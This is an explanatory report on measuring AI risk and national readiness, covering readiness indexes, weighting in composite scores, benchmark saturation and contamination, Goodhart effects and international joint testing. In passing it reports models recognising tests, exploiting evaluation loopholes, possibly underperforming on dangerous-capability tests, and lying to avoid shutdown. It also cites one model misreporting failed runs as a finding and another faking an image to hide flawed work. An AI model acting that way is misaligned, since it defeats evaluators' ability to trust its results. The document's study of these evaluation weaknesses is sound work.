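Early indicators need checking because they can be misleading. Qiao and colleagues describe an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, some of whom practised mathematics with an AI tutor that could give them the answers. These students did better in practice, which suggested that the tutor was working. But after they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI.

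Nobody can make this check for the last two rows of the table, where the evidence is mainly capability evaluations and expert opinion. Near misses help a little, although they don't show how likely a disaster is. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic have affected real systems, for example, and developers could report how often this happens per million tasks.

A few years without a disaster are also weak evidence that the risk is low. The Forecasting Research Institute's two figures for the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic are 0.3% and, with more capable AI, 1.5%. If the true risk were 1.5%, the probability of four years without such an epidemic would be 0.985^4, or 94%. At 0.3%, it would be 99%. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would need to see about 57 years without such an epidemic before considering the lower one twice as likely as the higher.

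## How can a government's readiness be measured, and should the results form one score?

A year without a serious AI incident is weak evidence that a government is prepared, because a country may avoid one by luck even if it has no agency that could have dealt with it. To judge readiness, officials have to look at what exists before an incident, such as laws, inspectors, testing laboratories and an office that companies can call when something goes wrong.

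Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) lists Oxford Insights, Stanford University, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Tortoise Media among the main organisations that rate countries on AI. In 2026, Qiao and colleagues graded 24 countries on 22 indicators for the World Internet Conference but published no overall score. The same year, the OECD weighted and combined 28 indicators into a single score, known as a composite index.

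### From 130 facts to 22 grades

Qiao and colleagues divide readiness into six dimensions: laws and institutions; the ability to test AI systems and control their risks; checks on whether companies keep their commitments; monitoring risks and responding to incidents; deciding who is responsible for AI agents, open models and supply chains; and international cooperation and training. Each dimension has three or four indicators. The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions of fact, such as whether an official channel for reporting AI incidents exists. A fixed rule for each indicator turns the answers into one of five tiers, which from highest to lowest are S, A, B, C and D. Assessors start with the conditions for Tier S, work down, and assign the first tier whose conditions the country meets.

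The indicator on laws, policies and ethical rules uses ten facts.

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | An AI law covering all sectors; binding duties for general-purpose, generative or frontier models; rules on AI-generated content; a national strategy; ethical principles; and a penalty, ban or other decision on a specific AI product |
| A | At least one of six kinds of AI legislation, plus a decision, an investigation or a regulatory meeting about a specific AI product |
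| B | At least one of the six kinds of legislation |
| C | A national strategy and ethical principles |
| D | Anything less |

A country with a binding AI law, a strategy and ethical principles, but no regulatory action, is in Tier B. If its consumer-protection authority opens a single investigation into a chatbot, the country moves to Tier A. Qiao and colleagues describe countries in Tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

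This rule sensibly gives enforcement more credit than paperwork, but it can produce odd results. A bill that a government has only submitted to parliament counts as one of the six kinds of legislation, so a country with such a bill and one investigation has two of the ten facts and is in Tier A. Another country could have eight, including a comprehensive law and binding duties for frontier models, and stay in Tier B because its regulators haven't yet acted. Tier S requires a decision on a specific product, so a country where every company obeyed the law might never reach it.

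Unlike the same report's risk grades, the tiers still come from a stated method that a second team could repeat. An official who disagrees with a country's tier can point out which fact the assessors got wrong, or dispute the counting rules, which Qiao and colleagues published. Under these rules, for example, EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy. General cybersecurity and data-protection laws don't count unless they mention AI, so a country that governs AI mainly through broad older laws looks less prepared than it may be.

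### Strong on standards, weak on incident reports

The table gives the share of the 24 countries in Tier S or A for nine of the 22 indicators.

| Indicator | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two thirds |
| Monitoring risks | About two thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | Around 40% |
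| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Permissions and responsibility for AI agents | Around a third |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | Around a quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About a fifth |

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries, or at most seven, have stable incident reporting. Countries do better on risk monitoring, although a government can hardly monitor risks well if nobody tells it about incidents. The difference is due to the tier rules, which let a country reach Tier A in monitoring without receiving a report from any company. The country needs an official body responsible for monitoring and an official risk report, and it must either publish such reports periodically or have issued a warning since 2024.

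Comparisons between indicators are therefore less reliable than they look. Tier A on laws requires any one of six facts plus either of two others. Tier A on incident reporting requires all three of these facts: an official channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record that the authorities have handled a specific incident. Some of the difference between "more than half" and "around a quarter" comes from the stricter rule for incident reporting.

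Missing documents make this worse. Qiao and colleagues used only public information, with a cutoff of 31 August 2026. They recorded a "No" when they found no evidence in their listed sources, though they warn that the arrangement may still exist. Suppose assessors find each real arrangement 80% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others. A country that meets all three conditions for incident reporting would then get Tier A only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time. A country with two kinds of AI legislation and two kinds of regulatory action would get Tier A on laws 92% of the time, because finding one piece of legislation and one regulatory action is enough.

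The choice of countries, by contrast, probably overstates the shares for the whole world, which could well be lower. Qiao and colleagues considered how much public information was available when choosing countries, so governments that publish little were less likely to be included. The findings on income are also fragile. High-income countries do better overall, but the lowest income group consists of Egypt, Ethiopia and India, so each country determines a third of the group's result.

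### How the OECD builds an index

The OECD (2026) published *The OECD.AI Index*, a technical paper, on 19 February. The index has five components, one for each of the OECD's recommendations to governments: invest in AI research and development, foster an inclusive AI ecosystem, shape an enabling policy environment, build people's skills and prepare for labour market changes, and cooperate internationally. For now it covers only OECD members. According to *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts, the paper's results for 2023 and 2024 differ widely between countries and between components.

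The OECD's index also differs in subject from the work of Qiao and colleagues, who examined how well countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. It measures how far countries have carried out the OECD's recommendations, relative to one another. The OECD says that the index doesn't measure overall AI readiness and isn't intended as a country ranking. An earlier project page, the OECD's *AI Index*, described a framework based on all ten of the organisation's AI principles. The published index leaves out the five that concern AI systems themselves, which include robustness, security and safety, so a country can score highly even if AI products there are unsafe.

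The OECD's paper describes how it fills in missing values, normalises the data, sets weights and aggregates the results. Nearly every composite index involves these steps, and each can change the rankings.

Filling in a missing value means estimating it, for instance from similar countries or the same country's earlier data. Qiao and colleagues instead record it as "No", which treats a government that gives no information as one that has done nothing. An estimate from similar countries treats that government as average for its group, which favours governments that are withholding poor results.

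Normalisation puts indicators with different units on one scale, because nobody can add dollars per researcher to a number of laws. A common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

One country with an extreme value can push all the other countries' scores close together. The United Nations panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. If an index scored these shares from 0 for a 0% share to 100 for the highest share, the United States would get 100 and China 20. No other country could get more than about 13, even if it had all the remaining computing power. If the leader's value on an indicator doubled while the other countries' values stayed the same, their scores would fall by about half.

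A country that scores zero on such a scale came last, but it may not have performed very badly. In the 2019 International Civil Service Effectiveness (InCiSE) Index, Hungary scored 0.000 because it came last of 38 countries. Analysts can instead use ranks, which reduce the effect of extreme values but don't show how far apart countries are, or z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a country is from the average. InCiSE's *Sensitivity analysis* reports how much the results changed when each of the three methods was applied before the missing data were estimated.

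### How weights pick the winner

Weights determine how much each component contributes. Aggregation is the formula that combines the weighted components, usually by adding them. For its Fiscal Advocacy Index, which is unrelated to AI, the OECD scaled every variable from 0 to 1 and added the weighted scores.

Take two invented countries with two components each, safety research and incident response.

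| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 90 | 55 |
| Incident response | 30 | 60 |
| Average with equal weights | **60** | 57.5 |
| Average with 30% on research, 70% on response | 48 | **58.5** |
| Geometric mean | 52.0 | **57.4** |

With equal weights, X is ahead. With 70% of the weight on incident response, Y is ahead by more than ten points. Y takes the lead once the weight on research falls below about 46%, only four percentage points below equal weighting, and nobody can measure what that weight should be. Equal weights are also a choice, because they imply that one extra point in research makes up for each point a country lacks in incident response.

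The geometric mean, here the square root of the two scores multiplied together, makes it harder to offset a low score with a high one. Ten more points on either component would raise X's ordinary average by five. They would raise its geometric mean by 2.8 if they went to research and by 8 if they went to incident response, so X would have more reason to improve its weaker component. However, a country that scores zero on one component also scores zero overall, so anyone who uses the geometric mean with the 0-to-100 scale above has to start the scale slightly above zero.

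Weights change real rankings as well. InCiSE's *Appendix B — Sensitivity analysis* shows the United Kingdom first, ahead of New Zealand, under the published index's weights. With equal weights, New Zealand is first, by 1.000 to 0.999. A gap that small doesn't show that either civil service is better, but it determines which government can claim first place.

One remedy is to publish how often each country gets each rank under different assumptions. In *Knowledge Economy*, Saisana and Munda did this to combine 115 indicators of how far countries have become knowledge-based economies. They ran many simulations with different assumptions and used the frequency of the resulting rankings as the final index. For X and Y, if every weight on research between 30% and 70% is equally plausible, X comes first in about 60% of cases. A minister who is given that figure will draw more careful conclusions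 than one who is told only that X came first.

Statistical checks can't settle which weights are right. *Global Innovation Index 2025*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), includes an audit of its index, which has 78 indicators for 139 economies. According to the audit, statistical soundness is necessary but not sufficient, because correlations between indicators need not reflect their real influence on what the index measures. For example, rich countries may have both more AI researchers and better incident reporting. The two indicators would then rise together and make an index look coherent, even if hiring more researchers did nothing to improve incident reporting.

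### One score or twenty-two?

The best argument for a single score is that it attracts attention. Global Government Forum covered the OECD's latest Digital Government Index under the headline *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government* (2026). None of the index's six dimensions would have made a headline alone. A minister whose country comes 30th has to answer questions about it, and a reformer inside the ministry can use the result to ask for money. Countries are also quicker to compare by a single score than by the 528 grades in Qiao and colleagues' study, which covers 24 countries and 22 indicators.

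A 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre acknowledges these advantages but warns that a composite can invite simplistic conclusions and disguise serious failings in some dimensions. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), the paper behind a Stanford ranking that uses weights set by experts, notes the handbook's emphasis on transparency and consistency and adds that weighting and aggregation attract substantial criticism.

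The handbook warns about cases like Country X. An official who sees only its score of 60 can't tell that it would cope badly with an incident. Separate indicators show the official where the weakness is and which agency should deal with it. They also leave the trade-offs to people who have to defend them in public, instead of building them into a formula.

Existing AI scores also disagree, which is another reason for caution. Levy Yeyati (2025) compared five indexes in *Are we ready for AI?* and found an average correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no linear relationship. With two more indexes, the average fell to 0.33. Estonia is 5th on the IMF's index and 32nd on Tortoise's, and India's best and worst ranks are 61 places apart, so a country can often find an index on which it does well. Some of the disagreement is harmless because the indexes cover different subjects.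 One of the original five, the OECD's Going Digital, isn't specifically about AI, and the Global Index on Responsible AI deals with human rights. Indexes with similar aims can agree closely, as the IMF's and Oxford Insights' do, with a correlation of 0.93. But across six of the seven, even the parts that measure innovation and research correlate at only 0.58 on average.

Levy Yeyati proposes a transparent composite index as a baseline and a second, flexible index with a common core and separate tracks for innovation, growth, social resilience and development. A country would choose the tracks that fit its priorities, though it could also choose those on which it already scores well. The flexible index would be fairer to countries whose strengths the usual indexes miss, such as Uruguay, which does well in digital government but poorly on measures that count patents.

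Qiao and colleagues' method still involves some judgement, even though they don't calculate a total. Each tier rule combines several facts, and they had to choose which of them matter. Under the rule on laws, for example, a national strategy makes a difference only at Tier S and Tier C. When they compare whole dimensions, they use the share of grades that are S or A, which gives every indicator in a dimension the same weight. A journalist could also rank countries by counting their top grades, although Qiao and colleagues chose not to publish a ranking.

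Separate indicators are a better basis than a single score for decisions about preparedness against serious harm, because strength in one area often can't make up for weakness in another. For example, a good research institute doesn't help when a hospital's AI system fails and nobody knows whom to call. A government that also wants a single figure could report how many indicators fall below a minimum. That figure is easy to understand, and a government can improve it only by fixing a weakness.

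### Inputs, actions and results

The United Nations panel found that existing governance instruments rarely measure real-world effectiveness, and the two readiness schemes have much the same weakness. Much of what they record is government inputs, such as staff or a new law, rather than outcomes for people, such as how much money they lose to fraud. Inputs alone may achieve little. The panel notes, for example, that access to AI tools doesn't bring equal benefits by itself, because using them well also takes data, skills and suitable working practices.

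Qiao and colleagues distinguish between adopting a rule and carrying it out, and as evidence of the second they require a record of enforcement, an exercise or a response to an incident. A country can reach Tier A for standards by publishing some, taking part in the international committee and having a work plan, even if no company follows the standards, and about two thirds of the countries do. Only about a fifth reach Tier A for deployment controls, which requires that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A measure limited to laws and institutions would have made these governments look considerably better prepared.

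But evidence that a government acted doesn't show that the action worked. A country gets the same "Yes" for one restriction in 32 months as for fifty, whether or not they protected anyone. Some countries may also have restricted nothing because no product gave them reason to. The rule on emergency response handles this better because it accepts an exercise with an AI scenario in place of a real incident.

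More basically, the OECD's index can't by itself show whether the OECD's recommendations work, because it measures whether governments follow them. A country that doubled its research budget, trained 10,000 civil servants and signed three international agreements could raise its score while fraud with cloned voices got worse. To find out whether following the recommendations helps, researchers would have to check whether high-scoring countries later suffer less harm for the same amount of AI use.

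Testing each indicator separately against later harm would be more informative than testing a single score, because it could show which parts of readiness matter, but it would also produce more false leads. Even if none of the 22 indicators had any real effect, about one would look significant at the usual 5% level. With only 24 countries, researchers should treat a single strong correlation as a reason to test it again in the next edition.

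Incident reporting shows what measuring results would involve. Suppose two Tier A countries each have 200 serious incidents a year. In the first, companies report 160 of them, and the regulator warns other users within three days. In the second, companies report 20, and the warning takes two months. Both countries get the same grade because each has a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling an incident. An auditor could tell them apart by sampling incidents from court files, insurance claims and hospital records, then checking how many had reached the regulator and how long the warnings took. Counting how often the same failure happened again after a warning would also be useful.

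Outcomes are harder to attribute to a government than inputs are. Losses from fraud may fall because banks improved their checks without the AI regulator's help, and they may rise in a well-governed country because more people there use AI. A catastrophe that has never happened has no outcomes to count. Drills are the closest substitute. Qiao and colleagues mention Polaris II, an exercise in April 2026 in which the World Health Organization and several countries practised their response to a major disease outbreak, including how information and staff would move across borders. An AI version could measure how long a government takes to identify the affected system, reach the developer and warn its neighbours. A drop from nine hours one year to six the next would be better evidence of progress than a new strategy or a larger budget.

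## When does an indicator stop tracking the risk it stands for?

A government that completes this year's drill in six hours, after taking nine last year, may be better prepared. It may also have run the same script with staff who remembered it, in which case the time fell without any change in the risk. AI indicators can stop tracking risk in several such ways, and fixing one sometimes makes another worse.

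### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer distinguish between them. In 2023, the best AI models answered 36% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science. By mid-2026 they scored around 95%, according to the United Nations panel, and the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 19% to 88% in under 18 months.

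Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best model on each with the fifth best:

saturation = exp(−(gap in scores / error of the gap)²)

The error is the gap that chance alone would typically produce. When the real gap is small relative to this error, the result is close to 1. Akhtar and colleagues found high values (0.7 or more) for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Saturation was only somewhat less common among newer benchmarks, affecting 43% of those released in the past two years, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

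Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 90%. On a test of 200 questions, the standard error of that gap is about 2.6 percentage points, so chance could just about explain it. With 2,000 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.8 points, which makes chance an implausible explanation. Akhtar and colleagues report that larger tests saturate less. This follows partly from their formula, in which more questions mean a smaller error, but it is still a good reason to write more questions. The count of 29 is less reliable, because whenever they changed an assumption in the formula, more than half of the benchmarks moved to a different category of saturation, though mostly to a neighbouring one.

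Saturation can also be informative. If a test is valid and every leading model passes it, officials know that AI can do the task, but the test can no longer warn them of further increases in capability. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every run, so the success rate on that range can't show whether its successor is more dangerous. Time and cost can still show this for a while, as they did when GPT-6 Astra's successor was faster and cheaper.

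Once tasks become too easy to track the risk, evaluators need harder ones, preferably prepared in advance. The United Nations panel notes that tests in which a model has to act in a working software environment cost more to build than a quiz, and that few organisations have invested enough to create them.

### Answers that leak into training

Contamination occurs when a test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data, often by accident. The model can then reproduce answers it couldn't have worked out. If it can solve half of the questions without help from memory but has memorised 40% of them, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. A successor that is no more capable but has memorised 80% would score 90%, which would look to an official like a large advance.

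Evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. But a private set doesn't stay private forever, because anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer. Evaluators can instead renew the test with material newer than the training data, as OpenAI did when it built a cybersecurity benchmark from 20 recent flaws. Renewal makes results from different years harder to compare, since the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. Evaluators can deal with this by keeping some old questions in the new test. A model that does far better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty has probably seen the old ones before.

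Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks no less saturated than public ones, and they advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone. Their evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if private tests saturated half as often as public ones, a sample of four would include two or more saturated tests about a quarter of the time. In any case, secrecy only protects against memorised answers, so a private test can still saturate as models get better at the task.

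Keeping a benchmark secret also prevents outsiders from checking its answer key. Anyone can check MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, because it is public. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder put 5,406 of its questions to 12 models and found 63 wrong answers in the official key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). A model that answered every question correctly would therefore score at most 98.8% on those questions, and one that scored higher would probably have memorised the errors.

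Benchmarks often have quality problems. Akhtar and colleagues found documented issues in 40 of the 60 they studied. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI recently reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to decide on the other four. A government that relies on a private test should at least have an auditor who can read the questions.

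### High scores and unfinished work

A test can be hard, fresh and correctly marked and still differ greatly from the work it is supposed to represent. Epoch AI tried to measure this difference by giving models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task.

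*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in October, in which the two leading models each scored 65%, the share of items they met on the graders' lists. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Someone who saw only the score might conclude that AI could do two thirds of the job.

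An index can miss such differences partly because it averages over them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 points overall and Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, while Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train for them, as schools prepare pupils for an exam.

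The 17-point difference is rough because Epoch AI used only 11 tasks in the October round. A single task that one model completes and the other fails entirely shifts the difference by nine points. The tasks also come from a research organisation, so a hospital would learn more from tasks of its own.

The Remote Labor Index covers more kinds of work, using real freelance projects on which human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent now matches or beats the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the index came out. Human judges are expensive, but The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that AI judges could not replace them. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5's 3D model of a building was still flawed,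 but it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture that could have fooled a judge who looked at nothing else.

Even on this index, a high score does not mean that AI could do a profession from start to finish. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show this.

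The same gap between benchmark tasks and real work can lead a security agency to overestimate danger. One group of experts in SaferAI's pilot suspected this when they called competition tasks too tidy. A sensible compromise is to run the cheap benchmark every month and have professionals grade a small sample of realistic work once or twice a year. If the benchmark score rises by 20 points and the graded work hardly improves, officials should trust the graded work.

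### Models that recognise a test

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness) and exploit loopholes in evaluations. The United Nations panel adds that a model could deliberately do worse for a time in a test of dangerous capabilities, with or without instructions to do so. In laboratory settings, AI systems have lied and cheated to avoid being shut down.

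A model that recognises a test may still behave in it exactly as it would anywhere else. The trouble is that an evaluator who sees good behaviour can't tell which case it is. Suppose that evaluators see a 20% chance that a new model would take harmful actions in real use. (All the figures are invented.) Their test exposes 90% of harmful models, and harmless ones always pass. If the model passes, the chance that it is harmful falls to

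(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Now suppose that harmful models recognise the test half of the time and then behave well. The test exposes only 45% of them, and the chance that a model is harmful after it passes is still about 12%. If harmful models always recognise the test, that chance stays at 20% and evaluators learn nothing from a pass. Because harmless models never fail in this example, a failed test would still show that a model is harmful, even when evaluators can no longer treat a pass as evidence of safety.

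Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by copying real files, real tools and the messy way people write requests. They can also compare test results with the model's behaviour after release. If a model oversteps its instructions once in 10,000 test tasks but once in 1,000 real ones, the test understates the rate tenfold. However, this comparison comes too late if the model could do irreparable damage in the first week after release.

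A third approach is to look inside the model. Researchers can train a classifier on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while working) to predict whether the model is being honest. The United Nations panel notes that outsiders can do this with closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. Reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers is easier, but it helps only if that reasoning is legible and reflects what determines the answer.

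### What a test of the model alone leaves out

Most people use a model as part of a product, with a search engine, a memory or access to their email. The Center for AI Safety paired its newer models with stronger agent software, so some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may be due to that software. Connecting a model to other software can also make it more dangerous. If a company connects an approved model to its payment system in June, the January test results are still correct, but only for the version that couldn't move money.

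Risk also depends on who uses a system and for what. Hospitals use general-purpose AI to cut the time staff spend on paperwork, but people also ask the same systems health questions, where a wrong answer could injure them. According to the United Nations panel, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. The panel also warns that several agents may clash or collude when they interact, which testing one agent at a time would not reveal. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks and criticises one-time tests that ignore how models interact with people and other technical systems.

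The remedy is to test the product as people use it, and to test again when its tools change. This soon becomes expensive, because five tools that a customer can switch on or off make 32 versions of the product. Evaluators therefore have to limit testing to the most common and the most dangerous versions.

Tests also neglect many of the languages in which people use AI. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but 44 of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied are only in English. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text. Suppose that a model's safeguards block 95% of harmful requests in English and 70% in Swahili (invented figures). A test with nine English requests for every Swahili one would give an overall rate of 92.5%. That is close to the English rate, but the safeguards let through 30%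 of harmful requests in Swahili, six times the share in English.

Translating the English test only partly helps. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money platforms and local languages. A translated question about credit cards wouldn't cover that scam, so people who know the local frauds have to write some of the questions.

### When a score has consequences

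In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a law requires models to refuse at least 90% of a published set of 1,000 harmful requests, and a developer's model refuses 70%. The developer can improve its safeguards in general, or it can train the model to refuse those 1,000 requests, which is much cheaper. Either approach will raise the refusal rate above 90%. An inspector can tell which one the developer used by rewording the requests. If the refusal rate then drops from 95% to 72%, the developer has raised its score while barely reducing the risk.

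Companies sometimes have an incentive to score low on a test. A company that sells coding software wants a high score in programming, but if 60% on a hacking test triggers expensive safeguards, the company has a reason to test half-heartedly and record 55%. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of good results on safeguard tests and poor results on tests of dangerous skills.

A developer can publish an inflated score without committing fraud. Suppose it tries ten equally good versions of its test set-up, each with a typical random error of three points, and publishes the best result. That result will be about 4.6 points too high on average. Fernandez-Llorca lists misaligned incentives and gaming of results among the systemic flaws of AI benchmarking, and argues that commercial and competitive pressures often put record scores ahead of wider social concerns.

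Incident counts and readiness grades are subject to the same pressure. If a regulator fines companies by the number of incidents they report, they will report fewer. A government that wants a top grade for incident reporting could set up a channel, pass a duty to report, handle one case and then neglect the office that handles reports.

Regulators can weaken the incentive by changing the questions without notice, though a company is entitled to know what the law requires of it. Driving examiners have a workable solution, which is to publish the skills and the pass mark but not the route.

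### What developers know and governments don't

A developer can run thousands of tests on a model before anyone outside has used it, and apart from a few disclosures the law requires, the developer decides which results a government sees. The United Nations panel considers that without rigorous independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety depends largely on goodwill.

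Selective publication can mislead officials even when every published figure is accurate. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests, the model passes seven, and the company publishes only those seven. An official would see seven passes out of seven. Medical researchers face the same temptation, so many countries require them to register clinical trials in advance. With a similar register for AI tests, the official could see that three results were missing. Registration would reduce developers' flexibility, since engineers often invent tests halfway through the work. The register might therefore have to cover only the tests that a company uses to justify a release.

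Developers sometimes disclose bad news. OpenAI said that Astra might be "Critical" more than three months before the AI Security Institute published its results. Developers also have a decent reason to withhold some details, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would help criminals. But a government can't know whether the next company will be as forthcoming as OpenAI. Even a legal right to the data would not be enough, because according to the United Nations panel, most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand such rapid change.

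### Four rules and what they cost

The first rule is to follow each serious risk with several indicators that fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three indicators misses a real danger 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. If all three are tests that the model recognises, they may fail together, and the figure stays near 20%. For cyberattacks, a government could combine these:

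| Indicator | How it could mislead | When to replace or recheck it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers of a simulated network, run by outside testers | The model recognises the test; nobody defends the network | When every leading model succeeds |
| Requests for help with attacks that a developer blocks | Criminals move to models they can download | When the developer changes its filter |
| Software flaws that criminals exploit | Victims don't notice, or notice months later | When the recording rules change |

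Three indicators cost more to run than one and raise more false alarms. If each gives a false alarm 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will give a false alarm 27% of the time. A government could run further tests after one alarm and restrict a model only after two, but it would then react more slowly to a danger that only one indicator detects.

Every published figure also needs a statement of its limits. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that benchmark makers analyse errors and justify construct validity. For Zero Energy, the statement would mention the absent security team and the setup error. Somebody can write this in an afternoon, but it has a political drawback, because a list of exceptions weakens a minister's headline.

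Indicators should also have an expiry date, and lapse earlier if the model, its tools or its safeguards change. For cybersecurity, six months is a reasonable limit. Mantell and Stewart report that the best downloadable model scores about as well as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Any conclusion that relies on a company controlling access may therefore not hold for much longer than that.

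Letting indicators expire means repeating tests and breaking trends. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its work tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If the task had stayed in, with full marks and the same weight as the other 11, the model's October average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. Running the old and new versions side by side for one round shows how much of a change in score comes from the test, but it means paying for both.

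Outside evaluators need access to the model with its safeguards off, to the product as customers use it and, for some methods, to the model's activations. The computing can be cheap, as it was for Zero Energy. Building the network and hiring people who could earn far more at an AI company are much more expensive, and testing may delay a release. Each additional person with access to an unprotected model also makes a leak more likely. Evaluators can reduce that risk by working on the developer's premises, but the developer may then learn what they look for and train the next model accordingly.

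The written statement of limits costs so little that no government has a good reason to omit it. If a government can afford only one of the other three, it should choose outside access. Evaluators who can run their own tests may notice that an indicator no longer tracks the risk, whereas an expiry date that depends on the developer's own retest leaves the government still relying on the developer.

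## Can countries agree on common measurements?

A government that can't afford its own evaluators could use another country's results. The UK AI Security Institute's test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, are public. But results from different countries are hard to compare. If, hypothetically, a British team reported that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a Japanese team reported 80%, the model might be less safe in Japanese, or the teams might have measured different things.

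To find out whether different countries' measurements are comparable, an official has to check that five things match or differ in a known way: how the testing teams define what they are measuring, which tasks they use, which model version and settings they test, how they grade the results, and how they report uncertainty. Government institutes have run three joint testing exercises since 2024, and problems arose with each of the five.

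### One model, three scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government bodies that evaluate AI, published the first joint testing exercise in November. Its US, UK and Singapore members each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school maths problems (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0). They knew that leading models probably already scored near the maximum on both benchmarks, but they wanted to compare their methods.

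| | Maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3% ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7% ± 0.3 |

In the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams used the same examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. If a rule had required 92%, the model would have passed in the US and the UK but failed in Singapore on these first scores. The teams compared code and logs and traced the differences to how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

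In the reading test, the teams used different prompts on purpose. The Americans had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving their instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. Both approaches are valid, but the American score is closer to what the model can do with skilled help, which matters more for a dangerous capability, while the British score is closer to what a casual user would get.

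The gap between the British and American reading scores is about 19 times what their error margins would predict from chance. The margins seem to cover only the variation from which questions are in the test, not from the choices of the team that runs it. An official who reads "73.3 ± 0.4" could assume that any competent team would get within a point of that. One remedy the network discussed is to report the range of scores across prompting strategies.

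Countries don't need to match every setting in their tests. In the third exercise, in July 2025, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia varied the settings of two AI agents in cybersecurity tests. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools had no significant effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could produce hardly helped. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

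The number of attempts mattered more. On 45 of one benchmark's 79 tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. A team that counts any success in ten attempts would credit the model with all 45 tasks, while a team that tries each task once would credit it with only some of them. A common standard could therefore fix the number of attempts and the temperature, and let evaluators choose much of the rest.

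### Who decides what is harmful

Grading the responses caused more trouble than settings did. In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore tested two models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, on requests involving privacy, crime and intellectual property, and on attempts to trick the models. A third AI model graded the responses, and then people who knew each language graded them too. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the AI judge and the people disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones. In four languages, they disagreed on 5% or less.

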